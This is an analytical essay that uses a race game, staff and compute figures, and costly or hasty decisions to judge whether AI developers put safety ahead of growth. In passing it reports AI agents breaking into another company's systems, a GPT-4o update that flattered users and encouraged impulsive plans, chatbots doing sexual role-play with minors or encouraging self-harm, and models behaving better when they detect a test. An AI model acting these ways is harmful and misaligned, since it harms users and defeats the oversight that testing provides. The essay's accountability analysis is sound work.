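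A company's best choice changes as *L* grows. If its rival is careful, rushing is better only if 80 − 0.17*L* is more than 50 − 0.05*L*, which requires *L* to be below 250. If its rival rushes, rushing is better only if 50 − 0.2*L* is more than 20 − 0.17*L*, which requires *L* to be below 1,000. Between those values, each company does best by matching its rival, so it is stable for both to be careful or for both to rush, and which outcome occurs depends on trust. When *L* is 300, a company should be careful only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will be. That threshold falls to 33% at 500 and 4% at 900. Above 1,000, being careful is better whatever the rival does.

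*L* includes only the company's own losses, which could be far smaller than the public's. Stricter liability would raise *L*, but only up to the point of bankruptcy. Another remedy is to make speed less useful, for instance by requiring every company to run the same tests. If a fast company beat a careful one only 60% of the time, rushing would stop being worthwhile against a careful rival once *L* passed 111, and against a fast rival once it passed 167.

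A safety-led company in effect adds the public's losses to its own, so it should stay careful in races where a growth-led company would rush. But both kinds prefer the 45 each earns when all are careful to the 30 each earns when all rush. A growth-led company therefore has good reason to support a slowdown that also binds its rivals, so this support doesn't show which kind of company it is. Its conduct while a rival is rushing is much better evidence, because being careful then earns it 3 instead of 30.

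### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI included a version of this reasoning in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

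The obvious objection is that one reckless company could lower everyone's standards, but a threat to match a rival's haste can also keep both companies careful. Suppose that in the game *L* is 100 and each company can see the other rushing and respond at once. Rushing then earns 30 instead of 63, because the rival matches it, and that is less than the 45 from mutual care. OpenAI's clause is a poor version of that threat because it applies only after the rival has released its system and gained whatever it could from rushing. A growth-led company would also welcome a respectable reason to drop expensive safeguards. If OpenAI ever used the clause, it could answer the suspicion that this was its motive by publishing its evidence about the rival and restoring the safeguards once the rival improved.

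Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In 2026 it changed its 2023 commitment to unilaterally pause training, and its current policy lets it argue that a model adds relatively little to the risks other developers already pose. That argument becomes easier to make as rivals become more reckless, which is when a fixed commitment would have been most valuable.

Anthropic's defence is that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. According to a summary by Fudan University, it made this argument in a June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human guidance. Anthropic proposed a coordinated and verifiable way for frontier developers to slow down or temporarily pause (Irish Times, 2026). In a passage quoted by the blogger Sloan, the company said it expected to do so itself "if other developers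 at or near the frontier also did so" and outsiders could verify it.

That is a reasonable position for a company that thinks *L* is between 250 and 1,000, but a company that did not intend to slow down could also take it, because the condition might never be met. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

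### Calls to slow down together

Staff at the developers made a similar request in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appears in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

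Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures, including Amodei's and those of the chief scientists of OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta, Shengjia Zhao. He reproduces a calculation that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. xAI was conspicuously missing. The percentages rely on staff numbers from LinkedIn, and signing is presumably easier when the chief executive has signed too. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous in a copy of the list by the pseudonymous akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*.

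Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape its language. The companies risked little by endorsing it, since the request was for government work on a slowdown that would bind everyone. The signatures are better evidence of what staff believe. More than a thousand people said that competition makes it hard for their employers to slow down, even though they have a stake in fast growth. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the wording played down the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the wording was deliberately vague, and that this was the right choice because it attracted more signatures.

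Amodei went further in September. In January he had called the idea of substantially slowing the technology untenable. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face intrusion suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He proposed three steps:

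1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. In the game, that step changes none of the payoffs, but it could give rivals the confidence they need when *L* is between 250 and 1,000. It also avoids the problem of too much information in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the harm comes from knowing how capable rivals are, because evaluators can report how careful rivals are instead. The second step is harder, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that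 some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws nevertheless urged developers to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve its lead. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies had less of a lead to protect, also responded favourably. The proposal therefore wasn't useful only to the leader, though it would have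 been attractive to a company focused on growth, whatever its position in the race.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, was less ambitious than the essay. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not pace itself further unless the whole industry did. He also read recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, because Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. The chief executive was therefore asking the industry to slow the process that his company's prospects depended on. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might sincerely ask for that slowdown while still pursuing recursive self-improvement itself.

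A month later Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. Lotz reports that it delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced the decision. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable.

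These steps count against the simple version of the game, in which no company slows down alone when *L* is low. But they are small. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all developers. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait by itself, and the gap is a rough measure of how much competition reduces its caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Other factors may have moved the price that morning, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would seriously harm the company.

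Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the reasons for the delay. The company was short of computing power in the third quarter, and a developer in that position might postpone a large training run anyway. The embedded evaluators could determine the reason if they could see when the chips became available and what the safety teams did during the six weeks.

OpenAI also stopped training its own models for a time. Altman said the Hugging Face intrusion forced it to, according to Axios. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a partial pause at Anthropic too. Incidents prompted these pauses, so they are weaker evidence than an unforced delay would be. In a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), Pachocki said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

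### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders believed that competition could improve safety as well as erode it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a race to the top. A company publishes its safety techniques for others to use, shares its risk analysis with the public, and shows that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success. Rivals then copy those practices to avoid losing staff and customers.

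The argument is most specific about hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice influenced them, and so mislead the other company.

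Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He stayed for less than a year before leaving the industry in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Anthropic's reputation helped it recruit a skilled employee, as Amodei's theory predicts, but wasn't enough to keep him.

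The race to the top also gives a safety-led company a reason to stay at the frontier. Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach judges that the plan to stay at the frontier has gone well, but that the plan to raise rivals' standards now conflicts with the large business Anthropic has become.

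The two-company game helps locate this disagreement. A company with no competitor has no reason to rush, so the risk of disaster is 5%. If a second company enters and *L* is 100, both rush and the risk rises to 20%. But if the first company was going to be fast anyway, a second company that stays careful lowers the risk only from 20% to 17%, and gives up most of its expected profit to do so. It could do more by publishing techniques that rivals adopt. If these halved the danger from a fast winner, the risk would be 10% even if both companies rushed.

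Whether Anthropic has made the world safer therefore depends on how fast its rivals would have gone without it and how much they have copied its safety practices. Only the copying can be observed, and only partly. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which seems to show that they copied it, but political pressure may explain much of the spread.

Access for outside evaluators is a clearer example. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his essay, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding this access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). No law required this, but OpenAI was under heavy criticism for the Hugging Face intrusion and had its own reasons to invite evaluators in. Three safety researchers it dismissed soon afterwards feared it might retreat from the promise, which OpenAI denies.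 The example will be much more convincing if evaluators still have full access after one of their findings has delayed a profitable model.

Companies can also copy each other's looser safety practices. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in 2025 and Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in 2026, but that order doesn't prove that one caused the other, since both companies faced the same competition. If the race to the top works mainly through hiring, it would be weakest at companies that rarely compete with Anthropic for safety-minded staff, perhaps including xAI and the Chinese developers.

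Customers also push safety standards up, since Anthropic wants companies to compete on safety, but this works mainly for faults that customers can detect. Amodei conceded a similar limit in a January 2026 essay quoted by Lockwood. He wrote that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI systems acting on their own, and that he believed "the only solution is legislation".

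There would be better evidence for a race to the top if several companies adopted a burdensome practice soon after a rival introduced it, without a law or a scandal to push them, and kept it when it began to delay their products. Recruiters' notes could show whether candidates really had turned companies down over safety. Evidence for a race to the bottom would be companies shortening their testing periods or choosing earlier launch dates in the days after a competitor's announcement. Developers already have the dated test plans that would reveal this, and an embedded evaluator could ask to see them.

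## Examining spending and decisions that cost the company something

Outsiders rarely see a developer's test plans, but they can see some of what it spends and gives up. Skilled staff and computing power are scarce at every frontier developer, so giving a safety team more of either usually means giving a product or capability team less. Decisions that lose the company customers, money or time are a second source of evidence.

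### Counting safety staff

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) tried to count the people whose job is to make AI safe. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as about 373 full-time staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed.

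The companies in that average vary widely, as xAI reportedly had two or three safety staff and OpenAI about 200. A few days after the column appeared, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Evans (2026). OpenAI's 200 safety staff were 4.4% of the smaller workforce. At 8,000 employees, it would need about 356 safety staff to keep that share, which would fall to 2.5% if it hired no more. Nobody knows what share to expect from a safety-led company, so the mix of new hires is more useful evidence than the total.

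Mentat points out that Olson's column didn't define "safety", which can cover researchers who try to make models behave as intended, testers who attack models to find weaknesses, moderators who deal with abusive users, and policy staff. If half of the 373 were moderators or policy staff, excluding them would lower the share to 1.7%. If a tenth of the other employees spent a fifth of their time on safety, counting that time would add the equivalent of about 213 people and raise the share to 5.3%.

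Older counts used narrower definitions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He estimated that OpenAI once had about 30 such staff and had about 16 left in August 2024. The later figure of 200 almost certainly covers different jobs, so it doesn't show that OpenAI increased this group twelvefold.

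Security staff are especially hard to classify as safety or commercial staff. A team that stops thieves from copying a model also stops them from removing its safeguards, which is safety work. But the model is also the company's most valuable property, and a company focused on growth would guard it just as carefully. Moderators are hard to classify for much the same reason, since their work also keeps a product fit for paying customers. A count of safety staff would be more informative if it included only people whose work no customer, insurer or regulator requires, and recorded how many of them can delay a launch.

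### What the companies publish

Published research is easier to count than staff. Of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues sorted, 24% were about interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, making it the largest topic after human feedback. Another 13% were about making models robust to unusual inputs, and 11% were about testing for dangerous capabilities. None were about controlling untrusted AIs, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it isn't trying to do what its developer wants. The mix partly reflects secrecy, since interpretability results reveal less that attackers could use than some robustness work does.

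*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample, covering January 2020 to March 2025 and also including Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. Safety and reliability made up 18% of the companies' papers on generative AI (383 of 2,157), compared with 13% at the universities. On this measure, the companies look more concerned with safety than academics do.

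The companies' research increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise once people use the product, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, and false answers. Strauss and colleagues suggest a commercial reason, since a company that studies whether its chatbot is addictive may produce evidence for the people suing it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the universities had no chatbot to protect and only 6% of their papers dealt with these issues. Academics also lack the companies' data on how people use the products.

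Another count, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tracked safety's share of published research over time, using 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. An AI model classified them by title. OpenAI's safety share was rising and Anthropic's was clearly falling, the opposite of what their reputations suggest. But readers pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate site, which Finke hadn't included. They also objected that developers rarely publish work that would help rivals build better models, so the published share probably overstates safety at all three companies. Because these errors run in opposite directions, the count can't be used to rank the companies.

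### Shares of computing power

Computing power is a better measure in one respect, because a chip running a safety experiment can't train the next model at the same time. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its computing for AI research and development went to safety between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). EconoTimes and the Chinese business outlet Yicai disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research computing that AI-driven research used, while Yicai's *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) describes it as safety's share within AI-driven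 research. If Yicai is right, Anthropic's AI agents used a larger share of their computing for safety than the company did overall.

The 6% is a share of research computing, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research used half of Anthropic's chips, safety would have had 3% of the total. One week is also a short sample, because a large training run would lower safety's share that week even if the safety teams did as much work as before.

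Anthropic's caveat is that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). That is reasonable, because studying a finished model generally takes less computing than building one. It would be a weaker defence if Anthropic's safety researchers were waiting for chips, so the length of their wait would be more informative than the percentage of computing that goes to safety research.

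Publishing such a low figure is modest evidence in Anthropic's favour, since a company interested only in its image might have kept it private. The timing also suited the company, which released the figure days after its chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown. Yicai expected the disclosure to put pressure on OpenAI and others to publish their own figures. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the outside evaluators it planned to embed would monitor such figures.

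Without verification, a developer could raise its safety share by relabelling capability work as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition of capability work that companies could not get around. They count doubtful cases as capability work because mislabelling capability work as safety does more damage than the reverse. If disputes became too hard to settle, they would consider counting even narrow safety projects as capability work. Under that approach, much research on human feedback would probably lose its safety label, because it also makes products more helpful.

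A company could also leave some of its chips out of the total. If it reported 6 units of safety computing out of 100 but had another 50 unreported units, the true share would be 4%. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between capability research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports.

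A developer that increases the share of its chips used for safety research must take them from capability research or from customers. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking chips from capability research delays more powerful models and gives safety researchers more time, while taking them from customers reduces service without changing the dates of new models. In Gan's baseline simulations, taking chips from customers early on cut the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous world. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

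Those percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but the distinction is useful for judging a company. Competition is a better excuse for refusing to slow down than for giving safety researchers too few chips, because a developer that fears falling behind its rivals can still free up chips for safety work by turning customers away. That would reduce its revenue, which a safety-led company should be more willing to accept.

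### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team. The team would try to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, led it.

That promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be less than 7% of the total by mid-2024 and about 2% a year later. OpenAI also left unclear whether the team would get its share at once or over the four years. A company that wanted the credit for the announcement could therefore have kept the promise without spending much.

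By most accounts, OpenAI didn't keep that promise. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and the team broke up. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Fortune reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. The report relied on about half a dozen anonymous sources, but it was consistent with Leike's public comments.

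OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. The most charitable explanation for the missing chips is that demand for ChatGPT had grown much faster than anyone expected. But a promise to reserve computing power matters only when other teams want it too. OpenAI could have answered the reports by publishing how much computing power the team received.

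OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, in October 2024. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and then its Preparedness team. Four closures in about two years are hard to dismiss as ordinary reorganisation, particularly after the first team did not get what OpenAI had promised it. Records of whether the teams' staff and chips stayed on safety work would show how much OpenAI cut.

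### Decisions against commercial interest

Any list of costly decisions will be biased, however carefully it is compiled, because companies publicise their sacrifices, leakers reveal lapses, and a launch that managers quietly cancelled may never become public. Reporters also watch OpenAI and Anthropic more closely than their rivals. The last two columns of the table below give rough judgements of the two probabilities that make up each likelihood ratio.

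| Decision | Cost to the company | Other explanations | Later change | If safety-led | If growth-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms, February 2026 | Federal business, nervous customers | Publicity, recruitment | None, and the court case continues | 50% | 10% |
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Sales to the public | Shortage of chips, legal exposure, publicity | A successor with safeguards went on general sale | 80% | 40% |
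| OpenAI rules out a 2026 listing, September 2026 | Later access to public investors | Weak markets | None so far | 60% | 50% |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks, November 2026 | A later model | Shortage of chips | None so far | 40% | 20% |

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the strongest example. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The federal government then banned the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

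The courts have disagreed about the designation. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #162* that a judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan.

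The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, only slightly more than Anthropic took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. The larger danger was that other customers would treat the company as a political risk. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers may demand extra protection in their contracts.

A growth-led company might have refused for the sake of publicity. Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026) describes a wave of users switching from ChatGPT to Claude after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, which OpenAI said contained similar limits. A principled reputation can also help with hiring, and Lazzaro (2024) had already suggested that distrust of Altman and OpenAI might be helping Anthropic attract researchers. But Anthropic had to refuse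 before it knew how the public would react, and it was defying a government that could seriously harm it. Few growth-led companies would have taken that risk, so the likelihood ratio is about 5.

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will lose business over a principle, but weaker evidence that they would delay a launch over a worrying test result. The Pentagon's terms violated a limit Anthropic had already set, whereas a worrying test result usually leaves room for argument. In early 2026, Anthropic also loosened its promise to pause training, so its firmness with the government didn't extend to all its own commitments.

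Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview have more possible commercial explanations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the chosen partners, including Apple, could use it to repair their systems first. Limiting access meant giving up sales. But a large, expensive model might have been difficult to offer to everyone while chips were short, and a single attack on a hospital using the model could have led to years of lawsuits. Calling a product too powerful to sell is also good advertising. A growth-led company could easily have made the same choice, though it would probably have looked harder for a way to sell the model sooner.

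Anthropic changed the limits in November 2026, when it announced that it would sell one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to the general public, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The unrestricted public release that Anthropic avoided in April still hasn't happened, so this isn't a simple reversal. It does suggest that Anthropic delayed sales while it built safeguards rather than giving up the market permanently. Records of how many chips it had free in April would help show how much of that delay was voluntary.

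OpenAI's postponed listing is weaker evidence, although Altman gave safety as the reason. He told Fortune in September 2026 that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". According to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026), his statement was the first on-the-record confirmation that the company wouldn't list in 2026. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June for a possible listing.

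OpenAI was already inclined to delay going public before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) cites a New York Times report from June that the company was leaning towards 2027. A main consideration was the SpaceX listing, which had raised $85 billion. SpaceX's shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. The war with Iran was also unsettling the markets. The July incident may have given OpenAI a sincere second reason to wait, but a growth-led company would have had enough reason without it.

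Postponing a stock market listing doesn't delay the release of models either. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for banks the day before the interview. Staying private also spared the company from publishing its finances and risks while it was under heavy criticism. But research on listed companies gives some reason to think that a developer will find it easier to be careful if it has no quarterly forecasts to meet.

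Altman has made the broader claim that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He defended the company's complicated structure by saying it must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". The postponed listing is a poor example of such a decision, because avoiding a bad market is obviously in their interest. Halting training after the Hugging Face intrusion cost OpenAI more, though the incident forced that decision.

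Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining earns a likelihood ratio of only 2, because a shortage of chips could also explain so short a delay.

### Decisions that saved time or won users

The entries below suggest that a company puts growth rather than safety first. Most concern the time between finishing a model and releasing it, when a developer can most easily save a few weeks. A safety-led company could have made some of these decisions by mistake, so none of the probabilities is zero.

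| Decision | Gain to the company | Other explanations | Later change | If safety-led | If growth-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek releases R1 without a safety evaluation, January 2025 | Earlier launch | Weaker expectations in China | Evaluation published in September | 35% | 70% |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card, March 2025 | Earlier launch | An "experimental" release | Card published about three weeks later | 30% | 60% |
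| OpenAI shortens testing, reported April 2025 | Faster launches | Automated tests | OpenAI defended its methods | 20% | 60% |
| OpenAI releases a GPT-4o update despite testers' unease, April 2025 | A more appealing product | Good results on other tests | Withdrawn within days | 20% | 50% |
| Meta allows explicit role-play, reported April 2025 | More use of its chatbots | Adults' freedom of choice | Limits for teenagers' accounts | 5% | 30% |
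| xAI releases Grok 4 without safety documentation, July 2025 | Earlier launch | Tests done but not published | Card published in August | 5% | 40% |

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could well be true, since a computer can run in a night what once took people weeks. But a tester who finds strange behaviour still needs time to work out what it means, and outside testers can't start until they receive the model. Some people also told the newspaper that OpenAI ran tests on earlier versions of a model, not the version it released. OpenAI answered that the versions were essentially the same.

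Shorter testing is about three times as likely at a growth-led company as at a safety-led one, but a list of the tests that OpenAI dropped could change that estimate considerably. If it dropped none, the shorter timetable would be very weak evidence.

Late documentation is easier to verify, because both dates are public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities, limits and safety tests, in mid-April. Google said that it had tested the model beforehand and that the first release was experimental, but that label is a weak excuse when anyone can use the product. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments that it and fifteen other companies had made in May 2024. Still, a careful company can finish its tests on time and publish the documentation late, so a three-week delay is not strong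 evidence of carelessness.

xAI had made the same commitments. *Lab Safety Culture* notes that the company released Grok 4 without any safety documentation. That was on 9 July 2025, and a model card appeared about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, it could have published a summary on the day of the launch at almost no cost. A safety-led company would have had every reason to do that, so the likelihood ratio is only about 0.13. The small safety team that Mentat mentions makes the charitable explanation harder to believe.

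The GPT-4o update is the clearest example of a company weighing a warning against favorable metrics. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

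In an unusually candid account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that a small number of users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery. It launched the new version because of the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI could measure the users' approval but not the testers' unease, much as employers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of pay can measure some tasks but not others.

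A safety-led company could have made this mistake once, particularly if it didn't think of flattery as a danger. OpenAI's disclosure also counts in its favour. The company said it would treat such concerns as a reason to block a launch even when the numbers were good. But the withdrawal reveals little, since users were mocking the product and any sensible company would have pulled it. A later launch stopped by the new rule would be much stronger evidence than the promise.

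### Meta and the Chinese developers

Most of the evidence on Meta concerns its consumer products. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits against another company, Character.ai, alleging that teenagers had romantic relationships with its chatbots, which then encouraged them to harm themselves. Meta nevertheless loosened its own rules to allow explicit content in romantic role-play. After the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would play such roles with users who said they were children, Meta called the newspaper's tests contrived but restricted teenagers' accounts. A safety-led company might let adults role-play as they like, but it would be very unlikely to do so before making sure that children couldn't.

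In July 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made freely available. This might count as evidence on the other side, because Meta had built its reputation among programmers by giving its models away and would lose some goodwill by keeping one back. But keeping a model back would also stop competitors from using expensive research for free, which would appeal to a growth-led company. The statement is therefore only weak evidence about whether Meta is led by safety or by growth.

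DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a detailed technical paper but no safety evaluation. Reviewers for the journal Nature later asked for more information, including about safety, and the revised paper published in September included an evaluation. In the meantime, anyone could download the model, and DeepSeek could not recall the copies. A likelihood ratio of a half takes into account that few of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors were publishing safety evaluations either, so the omission was less of a choice than it would have been for a developer in California.

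Public reports contain almost nothing comparable about Alibaba or Moonshot AI. Neither is widely known to have held back a finished model for safety, or to have had an internal dispute about releasing one. There may have been no such cases, or they may have gone unreported because staff at both companies rarely speak to reporters, especially foreign ones. Google DeepMind is also hard to assess, though less so, because any decision to give up a launch would have been made inside Alphabet. For all three companies, an assessor should stay close to the starting estimate and look first for dated records of models that were ready but not released.

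## Finding out whether staff can object

Outsiders often learn about a skipped test or an abandoned launch only because somebody inside the company objected. After harm has happened, staff are one of several sources of information. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, his parents, doctors and lawyers can describe what happened. But if a tester notices that a new model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, nobody outside the company has any reason to ask about it, so only the tester and a few colleagues can raise the alarm.

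OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026. They then argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the freedom to discuss risks without fear is an essential safety mechanism, because safety staff see the risks first. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the American nuclear survey gives their argument some support, since plants ran better where staff promptly reported doubtful conditions.

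An assessor therefore needs to know what happens to people who object. Finding out takes four steps: examining contracts and reporting channels, looking for anonymous survey results, tracing what followed particular objections, and comparing departures with those at similar companies.

### Contracts and reporting channels

Contracts are a good place to start because their wording is fixed. An assessor should look for a promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement clause), a confidentiality clause with no exception for reports to regulators, and any rule that lets the company withhold shares from people who leave on bad terms.

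Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who didn't sign within sixty days stood to lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI could also bar former staff from the share sales that were their only chance to turn equity into cash. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

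When the terms became public, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them. OpenAI dropped the clause, released former staff from it and said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Never having taken equity back is a weak defence, because a threat can keep people quiet even if the company doesn't carry it out. Many ordinary companies pay departing staff extra in return for silence, but OpenAI had threatened pay that people had already earned.

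In June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn*. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* identifies them as eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. The signatories asked developers to stop using non-disparagement clauses that bar criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. Platformer complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. The signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more.

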